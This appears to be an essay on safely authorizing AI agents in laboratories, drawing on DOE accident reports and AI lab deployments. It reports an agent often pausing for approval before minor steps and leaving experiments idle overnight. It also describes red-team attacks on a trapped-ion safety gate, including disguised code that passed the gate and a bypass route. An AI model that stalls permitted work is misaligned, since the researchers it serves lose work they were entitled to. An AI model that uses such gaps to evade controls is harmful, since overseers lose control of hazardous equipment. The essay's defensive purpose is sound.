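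An agent may be able to control far more equipment than it has permission to use. On a network that uses the Model Hardware Standard, an agent that needs one hotplate may be able to find, and perhaps command, every instrument in the room. A high score on a laboratory benchmark is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't authorize the agent to switch anything on. Nor does a prompt such as "find the best solvent", which states a goal.

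### From the facility to the day's work

DOE laboratories grant permission in stages, starting with the facility. DOE approves a nuclear facility's safety basis, while in an ordinary building a facility manager sets the conditions for work. Within those conditions, a line manager approves an activity, such as cleaning a substation, along with its hazards and controls. On the day of the work, a person in charge checks that conditions still match the plan and releases it.

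In 2015, Los Alamos recorded these permissions in a form called an Integrated Work Document. National Nuclear Security Administration and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *TA-53 Arc-Flash Accident* (2015), a joint investigation report, describes its three parts:

- Part 1 sets out the steps, hazards and controls.
- Part 2 gives the facility director's approval to enter the area and lists the hazards already there.
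- Part 3 releases the work. It names the person in charge and records who attended the briefing before the job.

At the briefing, the crew should ask how they could make a mistake and what the worst outcome would be. The document can also contain hold points, where work must stop until someone confirms it may continue. For repeated jobs, staff can reuse a standing document, but the person in charge must still inspect the equipment and brief the crew before work begins. A permit for an especially dangerous task, such as work on live electrical equipment, must also explain why a safer method won't work.

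### The live cubicle at Los Alamos

Technical Area 53 at Los Alamos houses a particle accelerator. The area's substation distributes power at 13,800 volts through a row of 28 adjoining metal cubicles. Switches can split the row into three sections, called Buses A, B and C. On the weekend of 2 and 3 May 2015, a crew was there to clean the cubicles and service the circuit breakers.

The planners first intended to keep the whole substation off for both days. On 28 April, maintenance staff proposed restoring power to Buses B and C on Saturday evening, partly so that the accelerator's vacuum pumps could come off temporary generators. The directors responsible for utilities and for the accelerator agreed, although the accelerator was ready for a two-day shutdown, and nobody repeated the hazard analysis.

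The crew finished Buses B and C on Saturday, and high-voltage linemen switched them back on at 7:04 p.m. Only Bus A, cubicles 19 to 28, remained for Sunday. At 7 a.m. that day, the foreman explained this to the crew in front of cubicle 18, where a tag marked the boundary.

At about 11 a.m. a wireman, an electrician from a trade that usually handles lower voltages, walked past the tag and opened cubicle 17, which was live. He removed the inner panels and sprayed household cleaner into the gap between a live metal bar and the grounded wall. Air normally insulates this gap, but the droplets let current cross it. The current turned the air into plasma, which conducts electricity well, and the arc spread to the other conductors and vaporized copper. The explosion, called an arc flash, threw the wireman to the floor with serious burns to his hands, arms, chest and face. Ambulances took nine workers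 to hospital, and two had to stay.

The foreman's instructions had been clear, and all ten workers had acknowledged them. The written permission was much broader. It covered wiping, cleaning and inspecting the switchgear, did not mention a partly live substation, and did not exclude cubicle 17. The planners had kept it general to give crews as much flexibility as possible, so the same document was used on both days. The linemen had a detailed procedure showing which sections were live, but the cleaners worked from the general document. To stay away from the live sections, they had to rely on remembering a briefing and noticing one white tag.

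The investigators thought that the tape in the area might have led the wireman to believe that cubicle 17 was dead and still dirty. Yellow tape hung across the aisle between cubicles 16 and 17 to keep people away from high-voltage testing, and cubicle 17 was on the same side of it as the dead cubicles. The crew marked cleaned cubicles with blue tape but had put none on cubicle 17, which they had cleaned on Saturday.

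The work document required a zero-voltage check, in which someone tests every conductor with a suitable detector while a second person verifies the result. Some wiremen thought the linemen had already satisfied this requirement by isolating and grounding the section. Others had each cubicle tested before they cleaned it. Nobody tested cubicle 17, although a lineman who could have done so was on site. The investigators concluded that either this check or a solid barrier in front of the live cubicles would have prevented the injury.

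The wireman was not generally careless. That morning he had asked whether a safety ground was in place, found that it wasn't, and helped install one. He was competent with switchgear, was allowed in the building, and had a worthwhile task, but he did not have permission to work in that cubicle and evidently didn't realize it.

The day's work release had other weaknesses. The document had a hold point to check whether power could reach the equipment from another source, but no space for a signature, so it was unclear who had to clear it. Saturday's person in charge was away on a training course. His replacement attended the Sunday briefing, then went to the next building to do paperwork. The investigators estimated that the door of cubicle 17 was open for at least ten minutes before the wireman began cleaning.

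The National Nuclear Security Administration (2016) also found that nobody independent of the job had reviewed the work documents, and that the contractor had not recognized that a partly live substation needed a new analysis. The agency cut the contractor's fee by $7.2 million.

An agent could repeat this accident even with the right instructions in its memory. A database entry listing a heater as off, like the tag on cubicle 18, records what somebody believed at the time. The agent should have to read the equipment's actual state from a sensor before any action that could hurt someone if the entry were wrong, and the work should stop if there is no reading.

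The accident also shows how one permission can undermine another. The directors' decision to let Buses B and C go live changed the conditions for Sunday's cleaning, but the cleaning document stayed valid. In a laboratory with several agents, one could restart a pump while another had permission to open the pipe. Control software could prevent this by suspending every permit that relies on a device when anyone changes its state.

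### Two accidents at SLAC

Nobody had obtained a permit for the work that led to an accident at SLAC on 11 October 2004. A field supervisor told a subcontractor's electrician to install a circuit breaker in a live 480-volt panel. Physics Today's *After Serious Accident, SLAC Experiments Remain Shut Down* reports that the breaker was for a ventilation fan and that the accelerator was running at the time. An arc flash burned about half of the electrician's body.

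The Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation* (2004) records that the order was verbal and that nobody had written a hazard analysis. The supervisor's managers told investigators that the panel didn't need to be live and that they would not have approved the job. Asking for a permit would therefore probably have prevented the injury. At Los Alamos, the crew had an approved document, but it was too general.

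A researcher who types "just run it now" into a chat window gives an agent an order much like the SLAC supervisor's. The agent may not be able to tell reliably whether the researcher has the authority to approve the job. Ordinary software should check for a valid permit before passing on the command, however urgent the message sounds.

A valid permit and a check of the equipment can't make work completely safe. In December 2022, a SLAC crew was following an approved electrical work plan when an arc flash injured an electrician during the zero-voltage check, according to the Department of Energy's *IR2 Electrical Arc Flash Injury Incident* (2023). The circuit carried 12,470 volts. The electrician had well over 20 years of experience, according to the department's *Electrocution Hazard* (2025). The check is necessary, but it brings a person close to the hazard it is meant to detect. A fixed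 sensor or a robot could sometimes take the measurement instead, if someone regularly tests the sensor against a known source.

### An agent with a permit

The University of Toronto agent that measured chemical samples worked under something close to a permit. Liu and colleagues report that before the agent started, the researcher saw a card listing its objective, measure of success and limits. The agent had written the objective from the researcher's message, so the researcher was also checking whether the agent had understood the request.

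To use the instrument, the agent needed both an approved card and a separate switch turned on. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time. Within the approved limits, the agent chose which well (one of the small cups in a laboratory plate) to measure next, whether to repeat a measurement and when to stop. It could not approve a campaign, sample an unregistered well, delete records or edit the log of its own actions.

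The agent also had no direct connection to the instrument. Software on the laboratory's server checked each request against the limits, confirmed that the sample existed, and opened a record for the measurement. A program on the instrument's computer then checked the method against a list and made sure nobody else was using the instrument.

The agent made 465 tool calls during the campaign, most of which did not involve moving a sample. The software refused or deferred 12, all in the first 52 minutes. Eleven of these were duplicate requests or attempts to use a busy instrument. The twelfth was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on the switch. After the refusal, the agent posted its request in the project's chat room for the researcher to consider.

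None of the refusals involved a forbidden method, an unlisted well or an exhausted budget. This reflects well on the agent, but it means the campaign never tested the limits that mattered most. The team also did not use the emergency stop. Before relying on such a system, a laboratory should send it forbidden requests, preferably with harmless samples.

The measurements themselves went well. The agent ranked potassium permanganate as the best of six oxidant systems by a wide margin, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same result. The agent also noticed two wells where the sample had probably not transferred properly.

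The campaign used exactly the 20 injections originally approved, so the researcher's informal increase in the limit turned out to be unnecessary. Another 12 injections did not count towards the limit. The agent had submitted 11 of them one at a time before the researcher approved the campaign, and the other was a blank run while the team developed the method. That was harmless here, but if each injection had used up part of a rare sample, the approved number would have understated the loss by more than a third. A permit's budget should include test runs and repeats.

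The size of a budget may also change how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements to the agent with different injection budgets. With tight budgets, it typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. With a budget large enough for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well on its 21st. The team ran the largest budget only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, if a permit includes a generous margin, the agent may use all of it.

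### An agent that writes the procedure and one that watches

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers that must stay very close to a set frequency. Feedback keeps each laser locked to that frequency, but vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock. An expert has sometimes had to drive in at night to restore it. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave this problem to Claude on test equipment worth about $700,000.

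Claude tried out recoveries on the equipment, studied the results and wrote a script. Engineers set the scope of the work and reviewed every step. More than once, the team's laser specialist stopped Claude from spending effort on something that looked right but wasn't.

After a disturbance, a laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still appear locked. The script therefore reports success only if the lock is stable and a separate measurement of the laser's wavelength matches the target. The crew at Los Alamos had no comparable measurement of cubicle 17's actual state.

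QuEra tested the script against seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each. The script restored the correct lock in 695 of the 700 trials, within about 14 seconds, whereas an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes. All five failures had the same cause in the test equipment, and the script correctly reported each one. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times without any deliberate disturbance, and the script recovered it every time.

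Claude takes no part in running the finished script, so engineers could approve the script like any written procedure. Claude needed a different permission to write it, because that work involved experimenting on real equipment and nobody could list Claude's steps in advance.

QuEra also had Claude tune the lock to reduce noise, this time with the model staying in control. Claude tried about 12,500 combinations of settings, and the system reversed any that broke the lock. None made the laser jump to a different frequency. Afterwards the lock held for about 19 hours without dropping, whereas before it had dropped 1.6 times an hour. The people in charge had approved limits for the search, since they could hardly have approved each combination.

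Claude was more hesitant elsewhere in the trial. According to elmerdata.ai, it often stopped for confirmation before anything it judged even slightly risky, so experiments sometimes sat idle overnight. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was too bold, which seems right. However, Claude was deciding for itself which steps needed approval. A later model might judge the same steps safe and carry on, so it would be better for the laboratory to decide beforehand.

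As elmerdata.ai points out, published accounts disagree about how much labour Claude saved. QuEra says its earlier, hand-written script took two to three weeks, while Anthropic says it took a team of four several months. The blog also reports that the earlier script succeeded only about 58% of the time, so reliability improved greatly whichever estimate is right.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave an agent much less to decide. The agent watched a qPCR run, in which a machine copies a DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling. When it recognized the target pattern in the growth curve, it asked the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chose to stop, the agent halted the reaction and cooled the sample to 4 °C. Anthropic's short summary mentions only that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, but elmerdata.ai's longer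 account includes the researcher's decision.

This way, the researcher makes one decision with the evidence in view instead of watching a screen for hours. Carnegie Mellon's agent, by contrast, could discard a plate and rerun its experiment without human approval. Both teams used the same hardware standard, which lets each laboratory choose how much to delegate.

### Approving each step or approving a range

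A person who approves every step can refuse any of them, but an agent can produce requests faster than anyone can consider them. At ten seconds each, approving QuEra's 12,500 settings would have taken about 35 hours. The Toronto agent was slower, submitting about one sample every 39 minutes during its longest unattended stretch. A person could approve requests at that rate during the day, but doing so overnight would repeatedly interrupt their sleep.

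More requests may also lead to worse decisions. Someone who has approved fifty routine steps may approve the next without reading it, which elmerdata.ai describes as approving by reflex. The blog has no measurements of this, but a review at SLAC found many incomplete permits a few months before the 2004 accident. Of the 31 permits it examined for work on live electrical equipment, 23 lacked the required justification for leaving the power on, and 19 were missing other required information. The findings don't show whether the people involved were rushed, careless or unsure of the rules. But even for potentially fatal work, a permit was weak evidence that anyone had thought hard about the risk.

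A laboratory could measure how often approvers miss errors by occasionally adding a harmless but plainly wrong request to their queue. If they often approve these requests, the laboratory should send them fewer requests overall or show the evidence more clearly. It should also check whether approvers have enough time and can refuse a request without having to justify the delay to an impatient colleague.

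Approving a range of work in advance avoids most of this. The approver can think carefully once, and the agent can continue overnight. But if the range is too broad, it may still appear to cover the work after conditions change, as the cleaning document did at Los Alamos. This is a particular risk with familiar work. According to the Department of Energy's *Arc Flash Accident at Los Alamos National Laboratories Technical Area 53* (2016), most serious events at DOE happen during routine or low-to-moderate-hazard work, when people may be tired, distracted or complacent. Agents are likely to do a lot of routine work, and the people who approve it could become complacent too.

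For most bench work, a narrow range is the better choice, provided that software checks every request against it and any change in conditions suspends the permission. A person should still approve the steps that change control sends for review, and these should be few enough for the approver to read each one properly.

### A one-page permit

Suppose the chemist wants an agent to find the cooling rate that gives the largest crystals of her compound from ethanol. Its permit might look like this:

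| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the cooling rate that gives the largest crystals |
| Place and equipment | Fume hood 3, with its hotplate, robot arm, balance and microscope, and no other device on the network |
| Materials | The compound from one named batch, and ethanol from bottles the chemist has scanned in |
| Ranges | Up to 2 g of compound and 50 ml of ethanol in each run; liquid at 20 to 70 °C; cooling at 0.1 to 2 °C a minute |
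| Budget | 12 runs and 600 ml of ethanol, including tests and repeats |
| Checks before heating | Airflow in the hood, the bottle's barcode, a thermometer in the liquid, and a camera view showing that the condenser is open |
| Agent may decide | The order of runs, the cooling rate, and whether to repeat a failed run once |
| Agent must ask | Before a second repeat, or before throwing away any crystals |
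| If nobody answers | Turn off the heat, and continue only with weighing and photographs |
| Named person | The chemist, or a deputy who has accepted responsibility for that day |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. or after 12 runs, whichever comes first; heating only while the named person is in the building |
| Void if | The solvent, a device, the software or the model version changes; someone starts other work in the hood; a check fails or gives no reading; the liquid foams or changes colour unexpectedly; the named person leaves without handing over |

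The upper temperature leaves an 8 °C margin below ethanol's boiling point. The entry for an unanswered question is there because of QuEra's idle nights. Without it, the agent would have to either wait with the heater on or guess what the chemist would want.

The agent could draft this permit, but the chemist should set the numbers herself or compare them with the hazard analysis. Each morning, she would look at the hood and then release the work. This check might take five minutes, and it is when she would notice a colleague's bottle of ether beside the hotplate. If a condition voids the permit during the day, the agent should not continue until she releases the work again, even if the problem seems to have gone away.

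She also needs a quick way to amend the permit, or people will change the limits informally, as the Toronto researcher did. The approver of the original permit should also approve any amendment, and the old terms should stay visible. The agent should be able to propose an amendment but never put it into effect.

The laboratory should keep the terms of an authorization in a single record that people read and the control software enforces. Separate versions will eventually differ, and an agent could then follow limits that a chemist believes she has changed.

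## Limits built into the equipment

At the Los Alamos substation, a solid barrier would have protected the wireman even though he was mistaken about which cubicles were live. An interlock physically prevents an action unless set conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven's interlock cuts the power when someone opens the door. An agent's permit needs to be backed by similar limits in the equipment, because the agent may also be mistaken about what it is allowed to do.

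### The hierarchy of controls

DOE's worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851, requires contractors to choose controls in a fixed order. They should first remove the hazard or replace it with something less dangerous, if feasible. Engineered controls come next, then written rules and other work practices, and finally protective equipment.

| Control | A chemist heating ethanol | An agent doing the same job |
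|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace the hazard | Crystallize the compound from water, if that works | The same, or leave dangerous devices off the agent's network |
| Engineer it out | A hotplate that cuts its own power at a set temperature | The same cut-off, plus software that refuses commands outside the limits |
| Write rules | A maximum temperature in the procedure | A maximum temperature in the agent's instructions |
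| Wear protection | Goggles and gloves | Goggles and gloves for anyone nearby |

The order reflects how much each control depends on someone behaving correctly at the time. If the solvent isn't there, nobody can ignite it. A working cut-off acts even if the chemist is distracted, but a written limit works only if she remembers and follows it. Goggles may save her sight, but they don't prevent an accident.

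A line in an agent's instructions, such as "never heat above 70 °C", is a written rule even though it sits in software. The agent may misread it or lose track of it during a long job. Separate code that blocks a command for 90 °C is closer to an engineered control, if the agent can't edit that code. A cut-off inside the hotplate is better still, because it works even if the network or the control computer fails.

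Engineered controls can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a corroded switch may look much like a good one until someone needs to use it.

### The filters at WIPP

In February 2014, a chemical reaction burst drum 68660 at WIPP, where engineered controls were supposed to keep the plutonium underground. The accident board's first report, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014), describes how those controls performed.

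WIPP normally blew its exhaust air to the surface unfiltered. If a monitor detected airborne radioactivity, the control system would stop the large fans and draw a smaller flow of 60,000 cubic feet a minute through high-efficiency filters. The first alarm came at 11:13 p.m., when nobody was underground. About a minute later, the reading was more than six times the level that triggers filtration, and the system started a filter fan.

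The switch was only partly automatic. The fan's damper, a movable plate that opens or closes a duct, used to open automatically. About ten years earlier, a sensor had begun to fail in the salty air, and staff had opened the damper by hand ever since. The alarm procedure didn't mention this step. That night the shift manager happened to be outside, investigating a popping noise at the electrical substation. He heard the fan start and opened the damper.

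The board said filtered flow began 56 seconds after the alarm, but its own timeline shows the manager calling about the damper ten minutes after the alarm. The contaminated air probably took 20 to 30 minutes to reach the surface, so he may have been in time with either timing, but only because he was nearby.

The whole response also depended on one underground monitor, because one of the other three was out of service and two were switched off. The working monitor had failed a test four days before the accident and returned to service two days before it. The manufacturer had designed the monitors for fairly clean air, and salt dust kept interfering with them. Employees told the board that tests were sometimes delayed for fear that a failed test would halt waste disposal.

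The filters themselves worked well. Each of the two stages had stopped at least 99.95% of particles in tests, so together they should have let through at most one in four million (0.0005 × 0.0005). Samples taken before and after the filters suggested that the system had actually caught about 99.5%, letting through roughly one in 200.

Most of these particles had probably gone around the filters, so a third filter stage would have made almost no difference. A bypass duct allowed the small fans to run without filtering, and two closed dampers were supposed to seal it. The dampers leaked by design, and engineers had calculated a leak of 225 cubic feet a minute, about 0.4% of the total flow and enough to explain most of the escape. Corrosion had probably made the leak worse, but nobody had measured it.

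WIPP's safety basis gave little weight to this equipment. It treated a roof collapse as the main way a large release could happen underground, and relied on weekly roof inspections to prevent a collapse. The monitors and filters therefore had the lowest safety classification. Staff could take a monitor out of service without approval from nuclear safety specialists, and changes to the ventilation received less scrutiny. But no roof inspection could have prevented a reaction inside a drum. Filters work whatever the cause of a release, so they are worth maintaining even when an analysis suggests they won't be needed.

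People responded much more slowly than the equipment did. At 11:42 p.m. the control room operator disabled the only working monitor because it seemed to be malfunctioning. Staff had come to treat its alarms as faults. Between 6 and 7 the next morning, the night shift went home without contamination checks and the day shift arrived. At 9:34 a.m., 10 hours and 20 minutes after the alarm, managers ordered everyone to shelter indoors when samples showed that radioactivity had passed the filters.

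During those shifts, 153 people worked on the surface. About 150 people gave samples for testing, and 21 tested positive. The investigation doesn't show how many of the 21 a prompt order would have protected, but managers could at least have told the day shift to stay away.

The accident supports DOE's preference for engineered controls, since the equipment acted within minutes while the people took ten hours. It also shows how an automatic control can gradually become a manual one. A laboratory that uses agents should test each interlock from end to end, for example by warming the hotplate's sensor and checking that the heater loses power. Nobody whose experiments would stop if the interlock failed should schedule the tests.

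Repairing a control is also a change that needs review. In March 2014 a crew sealed the leaking dampers with foam. Two days later, foam added to the duct between them overheated and gave off reddish-brown vapour, which could have led to a fire. The board found that the safety reviews for both jobs gave too little detail about the foam and its hazards.

### A gate between an agent and trapped ions

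Some quantum computers use trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers manipulate them. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, put a software gate between this kind of equipment and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The team works at Duke University and the University of Maryland. Their agent writes its own control programs, so nobody can list its commands in advance. The gate therefore examines what each program would make the equipment do:

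1. A syntax check looks for forbidden code, such as commands that would let the agent take over the host computer.
2. A simulator runs the program with software models in place of the real devices and records every operation.
3. The gate compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything passes, the gate issues a token, which is a digital permission tied to the exact contents of the request. The token works only once.

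The gate blocks any program that would exceed a limit. If the simulator can't determine whether a program would exceed one, the request goes to a person. A person must also issue the token for sensitive actions, such as turning off the field that holds the ions.

Some equipment is off limits to the agent. The gate rejects any program that would operate the chamber's oxygen inlet valve, and the oven that supplies atoms is not connected to the agent. In DOE's hierarchy, leaving the oven disconnected comes close to removing the hazard.

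The gate doesn't use a language model to make decisions, so the agent can't get an operation approved by arguing for it. Unlike Carnegie Mellon's system, which blocked an experiment when the equipment wasn't ready, the gate checks every operation in a program, even when all the devices are working.

The agent could still do useful work with the gate in place. It wrote a five-stage calibration and needed advice on only one stage. It needed much more help with cancelling magnetic interference from power lines, because it kept refining an approach that had stopped improving the results.

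The team tested the gate by running 1,932 scripts through the Maryland system, many of them written to get past the gate, and by making about 250 further attacks on its internal parts. The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts. It blocked every script that openly pushed a listed device past its limit, including those that built up to the limit through repeated steps. Nobody managed to reuse a token or forge the log.

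QLab, the Maryland laboratory, reports in its summary *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* that every unsafe or disallowed request was correctly blocked. That is true only of requests within the gate's intended scope, because some deliberately disguised code got through. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and several other gaps.

The simulator can miss commands that depend on measurements, because it assumes that the light detector always counts zero and follows only one path through a program. For example, it never reaches a command to raise the laser power if the detector registers light. The gate rejects programs it recognizes as depending on a measurement, but the same logic written in an unusual way can pass. In practice, the agent has to make most of its decisions between programs, which also lets the gate check each new one.

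Another gap resembles the outdated permission at Los Alamos. The gate doesn't simulate a program again once it has passed, so if the operator later tightens a limit, an old program can still run until the operator cancels its approval by hand. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the gate blocks devices that the operator hasn't listed. Any laboratory that adopts the design should find out whether it does before connecting anything dangerous.

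The system also has a bypass, like the duct at WIPP. A tool that scans stored files can run a program before the gate has reviewed it. The team left this route open to keep the agent efficient and plans to close it. They also plan to replace the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code, so that the gate would reject anything not on the list. This would probably block some legitimate programs, but that seems reasonable for hazardous equipment.

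### Slowing down before the limit

A fixed limit on each setting isn't enough for a process that continues after the command stops. A flask at 69 °C that is warming quickly may pass 70 °C even if the heater switches off at once. In *Safe-SDL*, Zhang, Que and colleagues (2026) propose a design for self-driving laboratories that deals with this problem.

The design starts with an **operational design domain**, which is the set of conditions under which the laboratory may run. Engineers write it as a list of inequalities covering temperatures, pressures, positions and materials. The chemist's upper temperature limit of 70 °C would be written as T − 70 ≤ 0, where T is the temperature of the liquid in °C.

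A **control barrier function** then limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of that domain. Let h be the remaining margin, which for the flask is 70 − T. In its simplest form, the rule is:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive constant that an engineer chooses. As the margin shrinks, the system must use it up more slowly, and when the margin reaches zero it can't shrink any further. For the flask, the rule becomes:

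dT/dt ≤ γ(70 − T)

If γ is 0.1 per minute, the liquid is allowed to warm by at most 2 °C a minute when it is at 50 °C, by 0.5 °C a minute at 65 °C, and not at all at 70 °C. If the agent's command would warm the liquid faster than this, the controller replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the rule. It leaves all other commands unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the controller has an accurate model of the process and enough control over it. If the liquid reacts and its own heat warms the flask too fast, even turning the heater off will not satisfy the rule. The laboratory would then need active cooling or a limit on how much reagent the agent can add. After the crew sealed drum 68660, a controller would have had nothing to adjust.

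*Safe-SDL* also borrows the idea of a **transaction** from databases. When the agent submits a request, the system locks the equipment so that no other agent can use it. The system then records the current state, simulates the request and tests the result against the limits. If the result is within them, the system carries out the action and uses sensors to confirm the outcome. If a stage fails, the system aborts the transaction and tries to restore the earlier state. Unlike a database entry, the mixing of two liquids can't be reversed, so the system has to rely mainly on the checks it makes before acting.

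In the paper's main example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulator predicts a temperature of 300 °C, so the system rejects the plan, and the agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The paper calls this a documented intervention but gives no measurements from it.

*Safe-SDL* reports no tests of its own. It argues that models need external limits based on results from LabSafety Bench, the test of hazard recognition, and leaves results from real deployments to a later version. Engineers already use barrier functions in robotics, where they can model an arm's motion well. It is much less clear that a laboratory could model an unfamiliar reaction well enough to rely on one.

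### When every command is within limits

Suppose a robot scoops 200 grams of absorbent from bin 3 and tips it onto the spilled nitrate solution. The commands are identical whether the bin holds zeolite or wheat litter. The arm stays in its permitted area, the weight and temperature are in range, and the token is valid. The gate for trapped ions would have no basis for blocking the commands, because it doesn't check whether an experiment makes sense. *Safe-SDL*'s list of incidents at self-driving laboratories includes misidentified materials that led to incompatible mixtures.

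To catch this error, the control software needs a record of what each container holds and which contents must not be mixed. Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, describe a system at Google that keeps a live record of the reagent, volume and liquid height in every well. Before a program runs, the system simulates it on a copy of the record and checks volumes, distances and chemical compatibility. In one trial, it blocked the agent from lowering eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then used seven tips. But the team worked only with dyes and water, so the trials never tested the compatibility rules.

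One trial also showed how such a record can differ from what is in the wells. The agent made a series of 11 dilutions, each meant to halve the concentration of a dye. The tips were too close to the bottom of the wells and mixed the liquid badly, so for three of the four dyes the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 at each step. If the factor was 1.45 throughout, the last well was about 34 times as concentrated as planned. The commands alone would not have revealed the problem, but the agent noticed it when it measured the colours, and an operator found the cause on video.

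A laboratory that handles reactive materials would therefore need several kinds of evidence:

- A barcode on each container, linked to the supplier's data sheet. The software should check the contents against known chemical hazards, not just against the procedure, which may be wrong.
- A record that follows material from one container to another, with weights to confirm each transfer.
- A direct measurement of anything that could be dangerous if someone mislabelled it. An infrared spectrometer can distinguish wheat from zeolite whatever the label on the bin.
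- Temperature and gas sensors that keep watching after the materials meet, in case nobody knew that they would react.

A measurement also has to be able to detect the error it is meant to catch. *Safe-SDL* recounts an automated synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which is sensitive to a molecule's structure. A second mass spectrometer would probably have missed the by-product too.

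### How much extra checks help

Suppose each check in a laboratory misses one dangerous error in ten. If the checks are independent, each additional check lets through only a tenth of the errors that the earlier ones missed.

Now suppose that the same model performs every check. Some of its mistakes will vary from one attempt to the next, but it may also have a blind spot, a group of errors that it misses every time. Let the blind spot cover 5% of all dangerous errors. For the other 95%, each check has an independent chance q of missing the error. Each check still misses one error in ten overall, so:

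0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

This gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that n checks all miss an error is then 0.05 + 0.95qⁿ. Out of 100,000 dangerous errors, the number that get through would be:

| Number of checks | Independent checks | Same model, with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 5,263 |
| 3 | 100 | 5,014 |
| 5 | 1 | 5,000 |

With the shared blind spot, the second check removes almost half of the remaining errors, but the next three remove hardly any. If the model made exactly the same mistakes every time, all 10,000 errors would get through no matter how many checks there were.

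Adding an independent check catches far more errors than adding another copy of the model. If the laboratory added a spectrometer that also misses one error in ten, but for different reasons than the model, two model checks and the spectrometer would let through about 526 errors, while five model checks would let through nearly ten times as many.

The 5% is only an assumption, but even with a 1% blind spot, at least 1,000 errors would get through, ten times as many as with three independent checks. The calculation for WIPP's filters failed for a similar reason. Multiplying the results for the two stages suggested that one particle in four million would get through, but the leak went around both stages.

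A laboratory can estimate how often two checks miss the same errors by planting 100 harmless errors and recording which ones each check misses. If each check misses ten and the checks are independent, both should miss about one of the same errors. If both miss five or more of the same errors, those misses probably share a cause.

Sensors can create the same problem. Suppose the agent and the software gate both rely on one thermometer in the chemist's flask. If the thermometer slips out of the liquid, both will get a low reading, and the agent may keep heating with the gate's approval. A cut-off in the hotplate that measures the plate's own temperature would still trip.

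## Stop-work authority: when an agent should halt, and who can halt it

Stop-work authority is the right and duty of anyone on a job to halt it when something seems unsafe. It is needed even where there are interlocks, because an interlock reacts only to the conditions its designer chose to measure. If a flask starts foaming at a permitted temperature, somebody has to notice and halt the job. When an AI agent runs the experiment, the laboratory needs to know whether the agent will halt itself and whether anyone can halt the agent. The laboratory can't rely on the agent alone, because an agent that doesn't recognize a danger has no reason to stop.

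### The right to stop

DOE's worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851, reproduced in FindLaw's *Management responsibilities and worker rights and responsibilities*, gives workers two rights. Workers may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical harm to them, and that there isn't time to fix the hazard through normal channels. They may also stop work if they discover that employees are exposed to imminent danger "or other serious hazards", so this right covers danger to colleagues and applies even when time isn't short. Workers must use the right to stop work responsibly and follow the procedures in the contractor's safety programme.

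The Department of Energy's workplace poster *Job safety and health* (2024) shortens this to a right to stop work "in imminently dangerous conditions". Someone who had read only the poster might think a strange label or a little smoke wasn't serious enough to stop work. Contractors must also let workers report hazards without reprisal, according to a pamphlet listed under the National Nuclear Security Administration.

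A laboratory can set a lower threshold for stopping work in its own policy. In 2011, workers at the Los Alamos plutonium facility had to pause as soon as they suspected that someone had broken a limit meant to prevent a nuclear chain reaction, even if they didn't think anyone was about to be hurt.

The rule covers only employees, so it gives an AI agent no rights. It also addresses only harm to people, so it doesn't cover a ruined sample. A laboratory that wants an agent to stop has to write the stopping conditions into the agent's permit and give people a way to enforce them.

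### Pausing, stopping, making safe and undoing

"Stop" can mean several different actions. Suppose an agent is warming the chemist's ethanol when the liquid begins to foam:

| Action | Meaning | Result at the hotplate |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Send no new commands, but keep the task open | The heater stays at its last setting |
| Stop | End the task and withdraw permission for it | The heater may still be on, because ending the task doesn't change the hotplate |
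| Reach a safe state | Bring the equipment to a condition in which people can leave it | The heater is off, while the stirrer, condenser and hood keep running |
| Undo | Try to put everything back as it was | Someone pours hot ethanol back into its bottle, which releases more vapour |

A chemist has to define the safe state beforehand, because it depends on the process. Cutting all the power can be dangerous, because it also stops the stirrer and any cooling pump, and a reaction that produces its own heat may need both. For the DNA reaction at the University of Washington, the safe state was a hold at 4 °C. Undoing earlier steps is new work, and usually nobody has analysed its hazards.

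### A swollen fuel plate in Idaho

The Zero Power Physics Reactor (ZPPR) at Idaho National Laboratory was a low-power reactor for testing core designs. It stopped operating in 1992, but its plutonium fuel plates, each sealed in a stainless steel jacket, stayed in a vault in the building. On 8 November 2011, a crew was packing some of them for shipment to another laboratory. The Department of Energy's accident board had video of the work, and the department's *Plutonium Contamination in the Zero Power Physics Reactor Facility* (2012) gives a timeline to the minute.

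At about 10:40 a.m., workers noticed unusual labels on two of the four storage containers they had taken from the vault. One label, dated July 1982, described a plate as swollen at one corner. The crew called a time out. At 10:49 the shift supervisor phoned the facility manager, who was elsewhere, and got approval to go ahead. Two minutes later the supervisor told the crew to proceed. A radiation technician asked for confirmation that the manager had made this decision, and the job resumed.

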